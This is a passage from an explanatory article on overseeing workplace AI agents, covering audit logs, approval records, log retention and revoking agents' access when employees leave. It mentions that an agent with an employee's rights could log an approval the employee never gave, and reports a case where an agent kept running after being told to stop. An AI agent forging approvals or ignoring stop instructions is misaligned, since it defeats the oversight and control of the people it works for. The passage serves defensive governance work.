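If an action goes wrong, the log should show which agent acted, for whom, on what instruction and with whose approval. For the customer report, a useful entry would record that the analyst's agent sent a file to a named address at 14:05, after the analyst approved it at 14:02. The agencies also advise recording which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved.

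The company has to keep this record while the agent is working. An investigator can't rely on repeating the request later, because an agent may act differently when given the same prompt twice. AI developers also monitor the agents that their own staff use.

Complete logs can be very large, and the agencies warn that much of their content is repetitive and hard to search. A company could keep the full transcript for a few weeks and a short list of actions for much longer. This would also limit how much private information the company holds.

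Agent Detector writes a log entry when an employee accepts its notice, but Canale and Soulis point out that any program running under the employee's account could write the same entry. An agent with the employee's full rights might therefore record an approval that the employee never gave. For the few actions that matter, a separate confirmation, such as one on the employee's phone, would be stronger evidence of approval.

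### When the employee leaves

Disabling an employee's login when they resign may not stop their agents. A key the employee copied from a service's settings page can work until somebody cancels it there. An agent with its own identity may also keep running, because its login is separate from the employee's. Giving agents their own identities therefore makes the logs clearer but adds a step when someone leaves, unless the registry records who owns each agent.

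Companies already automate much of this for people. Booth and colleagues mention SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems at once, as a possible way to do the same for agents. It would help only with agents that have their own accounts.

An agent's access is harder to remove when it shares a key with other agents. If three agents use one key, cancelling it stops all three, and a manager who depends on the other two may leave it in place. Colleagues may also still need a departing analyst's report agent. The company should then give the agent a new owner and new permissions, so that it no longer uses the analyst's access.

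An agent may keep running after an employee tells it to stop, as happened in *Capconvert v. Brown*. If a company's logs identify agents by name, it can check for this by searching them the next day for requests from the departed employee's agents.
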